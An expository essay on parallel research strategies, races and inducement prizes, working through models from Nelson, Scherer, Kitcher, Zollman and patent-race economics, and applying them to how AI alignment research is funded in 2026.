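# Parallel approaches, competition and prizes in ambitious technical programs, and their use in AI alignment

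## Parallel funding, races and prizes: the basic ideas

Funders of technical research often want a result that several methods might deliver. An approach is one distinct technical way of trying to reach that result. The funder may be a government that wants a weapon or a vaccine, a firm that wants a product, or a foundation that wants a scientific problem solved. Funders usually have to spend the money before anyone knows which approach works, and often the only way to find out is to build the thing.

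A funder using a sequential strategy tries the approach that looks best and turns to another only if it fails. A funder using a parallel strategy pursues two or more approaches to the same goal at the same time. Suppose two approaches each cost $10 million, take three years and have an even chance of working, independently of each other. Running both at once costs $20 million, and the funder knows the outcome in three years. Running them in turn costs $15 million on average, because half the time the first attempt works and the second never starts. The other half of the time, the funder waits six years for the outcome. The chance that at least one approach works is 75 percent either way. The parallel strategy therefore saves time in this example, but it improves the chance of success only if there is a deadline before a second attempt could finish.

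The calculation also changes if the approaches have a shared cause of failure, meaning a single fact about the world that would make them all fail. In the extreme case, anything that makes one approach fail also makes the other fail, so spending the second $10 million does not raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

The RAND Corporation, a research institute that studied development policy for the US Air Force, examined this choice in the 1950s. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) thought the case for a parallel strategy was clearest when the technical advance sought is large, when there is considerable doubt about which alternative is best, and when a prototype costs little compared with the finished system. The last condition explains why RAND favoured parallel projects in the early, cheap stages of a program, when a funder can learn about several approaches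 and drop most of them before spending becomes large. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, carried several approaches through to full-scale plants. Dropping approaches sensibly requires a selection test, which is the check a funder or judge uses to decide which approach has worked.

### Who chooses, who pays and who sees the results

A parallel strategy has one funder, but several approaches can also be tried without anyone planning it, in a race where rival teams seek the same result and the first to reach it gains most of the reward. The reward may be a patent, a market or scientific credit, and some mixture of these drove the company Celera and the public genome project when both set out to sequence human DNA. A funder can also start a race on purpose by announcing an inducement prize, a reward promised in advance to whoever reaches a stated goal first or best. The DARPA Grand Challenge,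 a US defence agency's contest for self-driving vehicles, is a well-known modern example.

Under a parallel strategy, the funder picks the approaches, so their variety depends on what the funder knows and is willing to back. Teams in a race pick their own approaches and may all pick the same one. The sponsor of a prize sets the goal and how the winner will be chosen, and leaves the approach to the entrants. The National Research Council's *Innovation Inducement Prizes at the National Science Foundation* (2007) adds that entrants don't have to prove beforehand that they can succeed to the extent that grant applicants do. A prize may therefore attract more individuals, informal teams and firms than a grant program does, and perhaps fewer universities.

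The three arrangements also differ in who pays for failure. A funder with a parallel strategy pays for every approach that fails, whereas in a race each team's own backers pay. The sponsor of a prize pays the winner and the cost of running the contest, and the losers cover their own costs. Entrants and their backers may together spend more than the purse, which can make the prize a bargain for the sponsor, but teams without spare money may stay out. Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes*, a review of the economic literature, cites a related warning from the economist Paula Stephan that academics may be able to work toward a prize only if other money already supports the research or they can find a partner in industry.

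A funder who pays several teams can require them to share their results, and can learn from their failures as well as their successes. Teams in a race have a reason to keep their results secret until they have won, and prize entrants have the same reason until the contest ends. This secrecy is probably most wasteful when it hides failures, because a team that doesn't know a rival's approach failed may spend money repeating it.

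Williams summarizes economists' worry that a prize that is too large may draw in too much research and lead teams to duplicate one another's effort. Such races also happen without a prize. Williams contrasts this worry with the view of the economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster that an important problem may deserve many leads at once. Whether the benefit of more leads outweighs the waste presumably depends on how different the entrants' approaches are, which a sponsor does not control. Much of this is theory. The National Research Council offered its own list of strengths and limitations "more as hypotheses to be tested than as empirically supported findings".

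### Grants, inducement prizes and recognition prizes

A grant is money that a funder pays, before anyone knows the result, to a team it has chosen for a plan it has chosen. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a large example from July 2026, in which Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supported Resolution, a new organisation that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Of the $160 million, $108 million is a base sum and $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. None of it depends on what the research finds. Resolution counts evidence that the problem is hard among the results it hopes to produce, and a grant can pay for that kind of result far more easily than a prize can.

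An inducement prize is offered in advance for achieving a specific goal. Raymond Orteig offered $25,000 for a nonstop flight between New York and Paris, and Charles Lindbergh won it in 1927. Orteig did not have to predict which aircraft or crew would succeed, and he owed nothing to those that failed. A recognition prize, such as a Nobel Prize, is given for work already done. It may encourage ambitious work in general, but it sets no specific goal in advance.

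Economists call grants "push" funding, because they subsidise the effort, and inducement prizes "pull" funding, because they reward the product. Williams reports widespread agreement that pull funding typically cannot support basic research, since the sponsor would have to define the discovery before anyone has made it. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), a speaker drawing on experience at NASA said that prizes work best when the government can state a specific problem and private demand for the solution might exist.

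### AI alignment and its rival approaches

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. Developers of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first train it to predict huge amounts of text and then adjust its behaviour. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. The method works only as well as people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model writes a program that nobody can follow, people's preferences are a poor guide to whether the program is safe.

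Researchers disagree about what alignment means. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), much current research in practice aims only for "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists largely don't understand what goals or values, if any, today's systems have. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) traces many of the disputes to differences over what researchers are trying to align, which for some is a model's skill at the task in hand. This matters to funders because two teams may both call their work alignment while pursuing different goals. If one team reduces a chatbot's factual errors and another prepares for systems more capable than people, success by one would not make the other unnecessary.

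Even for a single goal, there are many approaches. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) starts with value learning (teaching a model objectives that match people's own) and scalable oversight (supervising work that people cannot check directly, for instance by having AI systems debate in front of a judge). An annual survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), covers the field with about 800 links.

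The survey's companion website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, gives the reasoning behind each approach, which partly explains why opinions differ. Steering, for example, means altering a model's internal state while it runs, without retraining it. The entry lists about a dozen assumptions behind steering, including that models learn roughly human concepts and that deception is difficult for them. Someone who doubts either assumption will think little of steering. The website also describes pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers use light tools for reading a model's internal state to build detectors for things like hidden goals. These researchers treat deception as a real risk, but they rely on the same internal state, so both approaches would probably suffer if that state held nothing people could recognise. A funder who backed both would therefore have less variety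 than the list suggests. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the general point that each alignment technique fails under some conditions, and that the protection from combining several depends on how much those conditions overlap.

Many of the disagreements are about how well methods that work today will work on stronger systems. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a news article from early 2026, covered a range of opinion. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left a job in AI safety, seeing "no point" in more speculative alignment work when current methods would do. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8 percent even if alignment research made no further progress, down from an earlier estimate of 40–50 percent. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at the AI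 company Anthropic, was also optimistic in *Alignment is not solved*, written in January 2026, but thought developers were still working "on easy mode" because people could read and understand what the models produced. Leike expects many current methods to stop working in the same way once people can't.

Researchers also disagree about how many tries developers will get. Garriga-Alonso thinks they can fail many times and learn from each failure, while others, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, fear that there will be too little time for that. This matters to a funder for the same reason as the deadline in the $10 million example. A funder can try approaches one after another if there are many tries, but if there are only one or two, the approaches have to be ready beforehand, which favours developing them in parallel.

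Some researchers doubt that any approach to alignment will succeed. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment once a system is in open-ended use. A funder also cannot simply defer to specialists. In *Expert Survey* (2025), a poll on research priorities in AI reliability and security, specialists disagreed most about work on implementing safety mechanisms, as opposed to evaluating risks, and most alignment approaches are meant for implementation.

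### How funders pay for alignment research in 2026

AI companies fund their own alignment research. Outside the companies, nearly all funding comes as grants. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest outside funder. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and training of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders expected to give a total of about $1.85 billion that year. That total counts some money twice and includes policy work, so the amount for alignment research itself is smaller.

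Several of these funders already describe their work in terms of parallel strategies. In the UK government's announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI's Mia Glaese called for "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". The announcement concerns the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for some 60 projects. But fairly few people choose the teams. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written from inside the organisation, describes millions of dollars sitting idle for a year when it hires one grantmaker too few.

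Prizes make up a small share of total funding. By the end of September 2026, the Corrigibility Research Fund had paid $75,000 in recognition prizes for existing work on keeping AI systems open to correction. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a much larger inducement prize, of $5 million to $20 million, for starting safety inspections between leading AI companies. That prize rewards adopting a practice rather than making technical progress on alignment.

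### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on how well these arrangements work comes from mathematical models, program histories, observed contests, statistical studies and experiments. Models show exactly what follows from given costs, chances of success and overlaps between approaches, but nobody knows those numbers when funding decisions are made. Program histories provide detail that models lack, but they favor famous successes because historians seldom write about programs that backed several approaches and got nothing. Observed contests show who entered and what they built, but not what would have happened without the prize. Statistical studies compare many cases, but sponsors tend to choose fields that were about to advance anyway, so the effect of a prize is hard to separate from the effect of that choice. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning rewards at random, though usually for tasks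 far smaller than a research program.

Most of these weaknesses arise because we don't know what would have happened without the prize, race or extra approach. Lindbergh landed in Paris in 1927, and nobody can say whether someone else would have done so by 1928 without Orteig's money. Williams treats this as the fundamental problem in judging prizes and finds very little evidence that overcomes it. Nesta, a British innovation charity, found very few studies of whether inducement prizes had led to more innovation, and Rethink Priorities, a research group, found relatively little published work on large ones.

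A funder of alignment research has to use this evidence, though parts of it are thin, to judge whether funding rival approaches in parallel raises the chance that one of them succeeds, and which alignment problems suit a prize.

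## Mathematical models of parallel research

Suppose a funder backs n approaches that succeed or fail independently, each with the same chance p of working. The chance that they all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10 percent, the chance of at least one success is 19 percent with two approaches, 41 percent with five, 65 percent with ten and 88 percent with twenty.

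Returns diminish because an extra approach matters only when all the others fail. The tenth approach adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of success, and the twentieth adds just over 1. A funder who wants the largest expected gain after costs should keep adding approaches until the next one would cost more than the expected value it adds. If each approach costs $10 million and success is worth $500 million, the funder should stop at 16. Doubling the value of success raises that number only to 22.

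Lower odds of success justify backing more approaches, but only up to a point. At the same prices, the funder should back five approaches if each has a 50 percent chance of working, sixteen at 10 percent and fourteen at 3 percent. At 1 percent the funder should back none, because even the first would cost $10 million and have an expected value of only $5 million. A hard problem therefore justifies many approaches only if its solution is valuable enough to cover their cost.

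The formula ignores time, which was the one advantage of the parallel strategy in the earlier example of two $10 million approaches.

### Nelson's fighter and Scherer's reply

Nelson added time to the calculation with an example that *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells and criticises. An air force wants a new fighter and has several possible designs. Building and flying a prototype of one design costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The test flights show whether the design is good or poor. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40 percent chance of being good. The air force finishes only one design, and it picks a good one if it has found any.

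With a single prototype, the expected cost in millions is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100, or $90 million, and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes, the chance of finding at least one good design rises to 64 percent. The second prototype costs $10 million but saves an average of $12 million in later development, so the expected total falls to $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months. A third saves more time but raises the expected cost, so the choice depends on how much the air force would pay to have the fighter sooner. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are the best of Nelson's options.

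| Plan | Chance of finding a good design | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including $1 million per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 40% | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | 64% | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | 78% | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | 87% | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
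| Up to three, one at a time | 78% | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |
| Two at once, then two more if both are poor | 87% | $83.7 million | 51.1 months | $134.8 million |

The air force gets a fighter under every plan, because it can always finish a poor design. The example therefore shows how a parallel strategy can save time and money, but not how it affects whether a program succeeds.

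Scherer pointed out that Nelson had compared only plans for building all the prototypes at once. The air force could instead build one, finish it if it is good, and otherwise drop it and try another design. If it tries up to three designs before settling for a poor one, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, less than any of the parallel plans, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. This sequential strategy costs about $10 million less than building three at once but takes about 19 months longer, so it is the better choice if finishing a month sooner is worth less than about $540,000.

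The air force can also mix the two strategies by building two prototypes, then building two more only if both turn out to be poor. On Nelson's figures, this takes about as long as building just two and costs over $4 million less. If each month of delay costs $1 million, it beats every plan that Nelson considered.

Scherer found the same pattern in a larger calculation, in which each experiment costs $1,000 and has a 1 percent chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. A funder who has to run every experiment in the first year does best with 108 of them, which gives a 66 percent chance of success. A funder who can spread them over two years and stop at the first success does best to plan for 174, which raises the chance to 83 percent and the expected time from 1 year to 1.42. The second year of trials raises profits a lot, but a third or fourth makes little difference.

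A funder can also save money by starting with a few projects and adding more only if those fail. In another of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5 percent chance of working and the funder wants a 95 percent chance of at least one success. The cheapest schedule over six periods starts 6 projects, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and finally 17, stopping when one works. On average the funder pays for about 23 projects, compared with nearly 24 if it starts 10 in each period and all 60 if it starts them together. The exact schedule makes little difference as long as the funder can stop after a success.

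The more valuable it is to have a result early, the more approaches a funder should run at once. Scherer thought Nelson's fixed charge for each month of delay was too crude, because what is really lost is the benefit people would have had from the result in the meantime. If that benefit is large, the funder should accept some waste to get the result sooner, but if it is small, trying approaches one at a time may be best. If some approaches look more promising than others, the funder should try the more promising ones first.

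### Whether early tests are informative

Nelson's result depends on a cheap prototype revealing which design is good. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, tried to find out how often that happens. Suppose a project costs $100 million. If the developer learns nothing useful until the money has gone, it might as well choose the design that looks most promising at the start. If spending $15 million or $20 million would remove much of the uncertainty, the developer should start with several designs and eliminate the weaker ones as it learns more.

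Klein and colleagues at RAND drew on about fifty case studies of military projects. Testing a jet engine's new parts cost perhaps $5 million to $15 million and predicted the engine's final performance much better than a paper study did, although serious problems could still appear after $150 million of spending. Across 22 aircraft and missile systems, cost estimates became more accurate at a roughly constant rate as development went on. Since the early stages cost the least, this suggests that developers learned a good deal before spending most of the money. The most successful programs tended to test rough hardware early and to try several approaches to the hardest problems.

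Some of Klein's evidence is less encouraging. In ten of twelve radar programs, developers spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it, mostly to make the equipment reliable. A radar that worked in its first test could still be far from useful. Scherer, in a comment printed with Klein's paper, added that developers learn about different properties of a system at different rates. An early test might therefore show whether a design can fly but little about what it will cost to maintain.

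In *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969) studied real projects and concluded that managers could collect some of the economic data these models need and that ignoring it was costly.

### When more than one success is useful

A drug company can sell several new drugs, whereas an air force needs only one new fighter. Scherer modeled the drug company's case as throwing darts blindly at a board with 100 payoffs, most of them small and a few enormous. The thrower keeps every payoff hit, but a second dart in the same place earns nothing. At $6,000 a throw, someone with perfect aim would make 22 throws, taking only the payoffs worth more than that. On average over 40 simulated boards, someone throwing blindly did best with 50 throws. A few huge payoffs dominated the averages and made them erratic, so the exact number means little. In general, a funder has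 more reason to run approaches in parallel when it can use several successes and can't tell in advance which will be valuable.

The model assumes that the darts land independently. Scherer warned that real projects may not be independent, particularly if one organisation chooses them all and favours certain kinds of approach. Projects then cluster around similar approaches, and each one is worth less on average.

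### When approaches fail together

A shared cause of failure is a more serious kind of clustering. To model it, suppose that with probability c some fact about the world makes every approach fail. Otherwise the approaches are independent, and each works with probability p/(1 − c). Dividing by 1 − c keeps each approach's overall chance of working at p, so changing c affects only the correlation between their outcomes. The chance that at least one works is then (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p/(1 − c))ⁿ]. The table shows the result when p is 10 percent.

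| Number of approaches | No shared cause (c = 0) | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 19% | 18% |
| 5 | 41% | 39% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 59% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 74% | 49% |
| Ceiling | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The shared cause barely changes the chance of success when there are only two approaches. With ten, a c of 0.5 lowers that chance from 65 percent to 45 percent, and adding more approaches can't raise it above 50 percent. A funder who examines the approaches one at a time won't notice the problem, because each still has a 10 percent chance of success whatever the value of c.

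Now suppose the funder already has ten approaches, with c at 0.5, and can afford one more. Another approach that depends on the same fact would add about 1 percentage point to the chance that at least one works. An approach that also has a 10 percent chance of working, but doesn't depend on that fact, would add 5.5 points. With only a 2 percent chance, it would still add about as much as another approach that does depend on the fact. A funder with many similar approaches should therefore be willing to back one that looks much less promising, if it really rests on different assumptions.

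The shared cause also changes what the funder can learn from failure. If the first three approaches fail, the chance that the approaches share a cause of failure rises from 50 percent to 66 percent, and the chance that the next one works falls from 10 percent to 7 percent. After ten failures, these figures are 90 percent and 2 percent. A funder trying the approaches one at a time could then stop or look for something different, while a funder who had started them all together would already have spent the money.

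The model is crude because it treats the shared cause as all or nothing, while real approaches overlap partially, some pairs more than others. Nobody can measure c directly, either. Still, the model shows that a guess about overlap can matter more than careful estimates of each approach's prospects.

### When the funder cannot tell what worked

The calculations so far assume that a funder recognises a success. An imperfect selection test can reject approaches that work and pass approaches that don't, and the second kind of error limits what a parallel strategy can achieve.

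Suppose a funder has five independent approaches to choose from, each with a 20 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 67 percent. The funder tests all five and chooses at random among those that pass, or chooses none if none pass. If the test passes 90 percent of the approaches that work and 5 percent of those that don't, each approach has a 22 percent chance of passing (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05), and an approach that passes has an 82 percent chance of working (0.18/0.22). The chance that at least one passes is 71 percent, so the funder has a 58 percent chance of choosing a working approach (0.71 × 0.82).

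If the test instead passes half of the bad approaches, something nearly always passes, but only 31 percent of what passes works, so that is also how often the funder ends up with a working approach. Adding more approaches doesn't help, because the chosen one is no more likely to work than the average approach that passes. If the test passed only a quarter of the bad approaches, the funder would end up with a working one 43 percent of the time.

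With a poor test, the funder also often adopts an approach that doesn't work. If the test passes half the bad approaches, this happens 40 percent of the time with one approach and 68 percent with five, because there are more chances for a bad one to pass. The chance of a good choice rises by less, from 18 percent to 31 percent. That may be acceptable if the funder can discover the mistake cheaply later. If people are going to rely on the result, as they would on a drug or a bridge, the funder might do better to spend the money on the test.

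### Learning from failures

In these models, a failed approach is a loss, or at best a reason to stop. In practice, engineers often learn from a failure how to make the next attempt work. Scherer found that such learning favours a sequential strategy if a team has to finish one project before the next can benefit, and a parallel strategy if teams can learn from each other while they are all still working.

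De Meyer, Loch and Pich (2006), in *Management of Novel Projects under Conditions of High Uncertainty*, describe how two companies built the first full-scale plant for a new ironmaking process after a laboratory prototype had worked. The companies drew up detailed lists of risks, but when the plant started up in 1999, most of the listed problems never occurred and a long series of others did. Engineers learned about each of these faults only when it occurred, and then had to let the plant cool, remove explosive hydrogen, fix the fault and heat everything up again. The plant was running successfully by March 2001, while competing technologies had failed. If the companies had built several plants from the same prototype and kept the best one, the plants might well have had much the same faults.

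Researchers on project management call the practice of running independent attempts and keeping the best one selectionism. Sommer and Loch (2004), in *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty*, used a simulation to compare it with trial and error, in which one team keeps changing its plan as it learns. Their model represents each combination of design choices as a point on a landscape, where height is the payoff, and a team improves its design by moving uphill from its starting point. If the choices interact strongly, the landscape has many peaks and a team can easily get stuck on a low one. Starting several teams in different places makes it more likely that one finds a high peak, so more complex problems ordinarily justify more parallel attempts.

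Sommer and Loch found that the result can change if the teams are unaware of some factors that affect the payoff, and that the best number of parallel attempts may then fall as the problem becomes more complex. De Meyer and colleagues explain that in a simple problem, a team can overlook one factor and still make good decisions about the rest. In a complex problem the factors depend on each other, so overlooking one can spoil the decisions about all the others, and comparing the attempts reveals little about which would work in the real world.

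Whether a funder can test the attempts realistically is therefore crucial. Sommer and Loch found that trial and error is better than selectionism when there are unforeseen factors and teams can't run their trials in the conditions where people will use the product. As with the poor selection test, the funder is then choosing among approaches on evidence that doesn't predict success. De Meyer and colleagues suggest that it may be necessary to learn enough to reach fairly stable ground before running several attempts in parallel. This is in tension with the usual advice to try many approaches early, while they are cheap. Which advice is right presumably depends on whether cheap early tests help predict which approaches will succeed.

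### How scientists divide themselves between approaches

Often nobody can assign scientists to approaches, so philosophers of science have asked whether scientists who choose for themselves will spread out enough. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) describes a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that the X-ray approach is more likely to work, so each chemist sensibly chooses it. None of them finds the answer, because only model-building would have worked.

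Kitcher supposes that the chance of success with an approach rises as more people work on it, quickly at first and then more slowly. In one version, there are two approaches, and n people working on approach i succeed with probability pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)), where pᵢ is the chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two approaches can't both work. If there are N people, the best number to put on the better approach is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k. The community should split if it is large, if extra people help quickly, or if the two approaches are close in promise.

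Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.2, and the two approaches have limits of 50 percent and 30 percent. If everyone works on the better one, the community has a 49 percent chance of finding the structure. The best split puts 11 chemists on the better approach and 9 on the other, which raises the chance to 69.5 percent.

Selfish chemists can come surprisingly close to this. Kitcher imagines that whoever finds the structure wins a coveted prize, and that everyone using the successful approach has an equal chance of winning it. A crowded approach is then less attractive, because more people would share the chance of winning. In the example, chemists keep switching until 14 are on the better approach and 6 on the other, and the community has a 68 percent chance of success. Competition for credit does most of the work of a wise funder here. (Whether it also attracts too many people in total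 is a separate question, which belongs to the economics of races.)

This result is fragile. If an approach needs a critical mass of people to have much chance of success, a lone chemist gains nothing by switching to it, and everyone may stay where they are. Kitcher's solution is to have laboratory directors who can move a whole group at once, and a funder who pays for a complete team would have the same effect. The result also depends on the chemists knowing roughly how promising each approach is and how many people are working on it. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*, weakened the assumptions of models like this in simulations and found that the results didn't hold up and, under some conditions, reversed.

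Scientific custom gives nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, however close the others were. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends this priority rule as a way of spreading effort across research programs so that society benefits as much as possible. A second discovery usually adds little, so it makes some sense to give scientists little reason to aim for second place. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that this defence assumes findings can be replicated. The priority rule discourages scientists from checking, because whoever repeats an experiment comes second. Kitcher's model likewise assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer, and if they can't, a race may reward the first team to pass a poor test.

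Scientists can also abandon a good approach too soon. In 1954, a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea decades later and won a Nobel Prize for it.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman built models of how sharing results can lead a whole group to abandon the better of two options. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes and tests these models. A group of doctors can prescribe an old drug that works half the time or a new one that, unknown to them, works slightly more often. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better, based on their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to. If early results for the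 new drug are unlucky and everyone hears about them, all the doctors may go back to the old drug. They then collect no more evidence about the new drug, so they never discover that it works better.

Zollman found that groups with fewer links between members learned more slowly but were more likely to settle on the better drug, because a run of misleading results didn't reach everybody. Stubborn doctors had a similar effect. In both cases, the group benefited from keeping a variety of opinions for a while. Wu reports in *Better than Best* that, in groups solving complex problems, people who copy a solution chosen at random from those better than their own can outperform people who always copy the best one.

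Zollman's result supports keeping rival teams apart, and perhaps even the secrecy that comes with races, but only in a small range of cases. In the original simulations the new drug worked 50.1 percent of the time and the old one 50 percent, so it was exceptionally hard for the doctors to tell which was better. Rosenstock and colleagues varied the success rates, the amount of data and the size of the group, and ran at least 10,000 simulations for each setting. Less communication helped only when there were few researchers, little data in each round and almost no difference between the options, and otherwise it just slowed the researchers down.

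A funder therefore needs a specific reason to stop teams from seeing each other's results. If the funder worries that every team will abandon an approach after one discouraging experiment, it can pay a team to continue and still let all the teams share their results.

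## Economic models of races and prizes

Kitcher took the number of chemists as given and asked how they would divide between approaches. Firms and prize entrants also decide whether to take part. Each team considers what it might win and ignores how its entry affects everyone else, so a reward may attract more or fewer teams than the result justifies.

### How many teams enter

Suppose a sponsor offers $1 million for the solution to a problem. Entering costs a team $100,000, and each team has a 20 percent chance of success, independently of the others. If several teams succeed, the sponsor gives the whole prize to one of them, chosen at random. The chance that at least one of n teams succeeds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, by the formula in the previous section. Every team is equally likely to win, so each team's expected winnings are $1 million × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/n.

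A team with no rivals can expect $200,000. With eight teams, each can expect about $104,000, which covers the cost of entering. A ninth team would reduce that to $96,000, which would not cover the cost, so eight teams will enter if entry is open.

Whether eight teams is too many depends on what the solution is worth to society, which may be much more than the prize. The table subtracts the teams' costs from the expected value of a solution. It leaves out the prize because it only moves money from the sponsor to the winner.

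| Teams | Chance of a solution | Expected winnings per team | Net benefit if a solution is worth $1 million | Net benefit if a solution is worth $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $200,000 | $100,000 | $1.90 million |
| 4 | 59% | $148,000 | $190,000 | $5.50 million |
| 8 | 83% | $104,000 | $32,000 | $7.52 million |
| 9 | 87% | $96,000 | −$34,000 | $7.76 million |
| 14 | 96% | $68,000 | −$444,000 | $8.16 million |

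If the solution is worth $1 million, the best number of teams is four. A fifth team costs $100,000 but raises the chance of a solution by only about 8 percentage points, which is worth $82,000. It enters anyway because it can expect to win $134,000, about $52,000 of which comes out of its rivals' expected winnings.

If the solution is worth $10 million, the best number of teams is fourteen. A ninth team would add $336,000 of expected value for society, but it stays out because its expected winnings are less than its costs. A prize of $1 million attracts the right number of teams only if the solution is worth between about $2.4 million and $3 million.

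The sponsor can correct the number of entrants by changing the prize. On these figures, $700,000 would attract four teams and $1.5 million would attract fourteen. Offering $10 million, the full value of a solution, would be a mistake because 99 teams would enter and spend a total of $9.9 million.

Real sponsors don't know the costs and odds this precisely. Williams describes how economists working on a prize-like scheme for a malaria vaccine instead estimated what companies typically earn from a new commercial drug and aimed for a reward of roughly that size.

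### Patent races

In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) found similar overspending when firms race for a patent. Each of n identical firms invests a sum x at the start, and the first to succeed takes the whole reward. A larger investment makes early success more likely, but the date is still random. If h(x) is a firm's rate of success per year, the first discovery takes 1/(n × h(x)) years on average. When another firm joins, the others invest less because they are less likely to win. The first discovery still comes sooner on average, because the extra firm more than makes up for their cuts.

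Loury assumed that the winner's reward equals the value to society, as in the $1 million case above, and found two kinds of waste. Each firm invests too much, because it ignores the harm to its rivals' chances, and too many firms enter. Firms stop entering once expected profits reach zero if they need a certain scale to be efficient. If returns instead diminish from the first dollar, a small investment is always profitable, so firms never stop entering. Pankaj Tandon's *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* (1983) belongs to the same literature.

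Rivalry can also lead to too little research. Kamien and Schwartz (1974), in *Risky R&D with Rivalry*, modeled a firm that doesn't know how much work a project needs or when a rival might finish first. The threat of a rival can deter the firm from a project it would otherwise have started, just as a team with costs of $150,000 in the prize example would enter alone but not against three rivals. In the model, a firm that does start never gives up early because of the competition. It plans to keep increasing its spending until somebody succeeds.

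Doraszelski (2012), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, showed that the prediction of too much research also depends critically on the assumption that the losers get nothing. Without that assumption, firms still generally fail to choose the best level of effort, but the reasons vary with the strength of patent protection. For example, a slower firm that can copy the winner and still make money presumably has less reason to hurry.

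### Patents, prizes and research contracts

A funder could avoid the race by choosing the teams and paying them through a grant or research contract. Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared research contracts with prizes and patents and found that the best choice depends on what the funder and the researchers each know.

Unlike prizes and contracts, a patent lets its owner charge far more than the product costs to make, so some people who would have paid that cost go without the product. Governments pay for prizes and contracts out of taxes, which also do some economic harm, but usually less when they fall on many goods rather than one. The case for patents therefore rests on researchers knowing something that the funder doesn't. The table follows the reasoning in *Intellectual Property* (Gallini and Scotchmer, 2002), a review that builds on Wright.

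| What the funder knows | Likely best choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The value of the result, and the researchers' costs and odds | Contract, or a prize of the right size | The funder can get the right number of teams without monopoly pricing |
| The value, but not the costs or odds | Prize | Researchers use their own knowledge to decide whether to enter |
| Neither | Patent | Researchers also have to judge the value, and lose money if they judge badly |

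Suppose a funder correctly values a solution at $1 million and agrees to cover the costs of four teams, expecting each to spend $100,000. If each team actually needs $250,000, the funder spends $1 million on a 59 percent chance of a solution. If the funder had offered a $1 million prize instead, nobody would have entered, which would have been the right result because even the first attempt costs more than it is worth.

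Patents become more attractive when the funder doesn't know the value either. A firm with a patent earns more if customers want the product more, so it has a reason to avoid projects of little value. Spulber's *Prices versus Prizes* (2014) likewise defends market prices as signals that guide inventors, and rejects the argument that governments should replace them with prizes to avoid the harm from monopoly pricing.

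Wright's case for patents assumes that the funder has to set the reward before learning what the invention is worth. Williams describes a proposal by Michael Kremer that would remove this constraint. Firms would bid for a finished patent at auction, and the government would usually buy it for somewhat more than the auction price and let everyone use the invention. In a few cases, chosen at random, the highest bidder would get the patent, which would give firms a reason to bid honestly. The scheme could fail if the bidders colluded.

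None of the three arrangements is good at combining what different researchers know. Gallini and Scotchmer imagine two firms able to develop the same product. One could do it cheaply but thinks the market is small, while the other has high costs but good evidence that the market is large. The first firm should go ahead, but without the second firm's evidence it may not, and then nobody develops the product.

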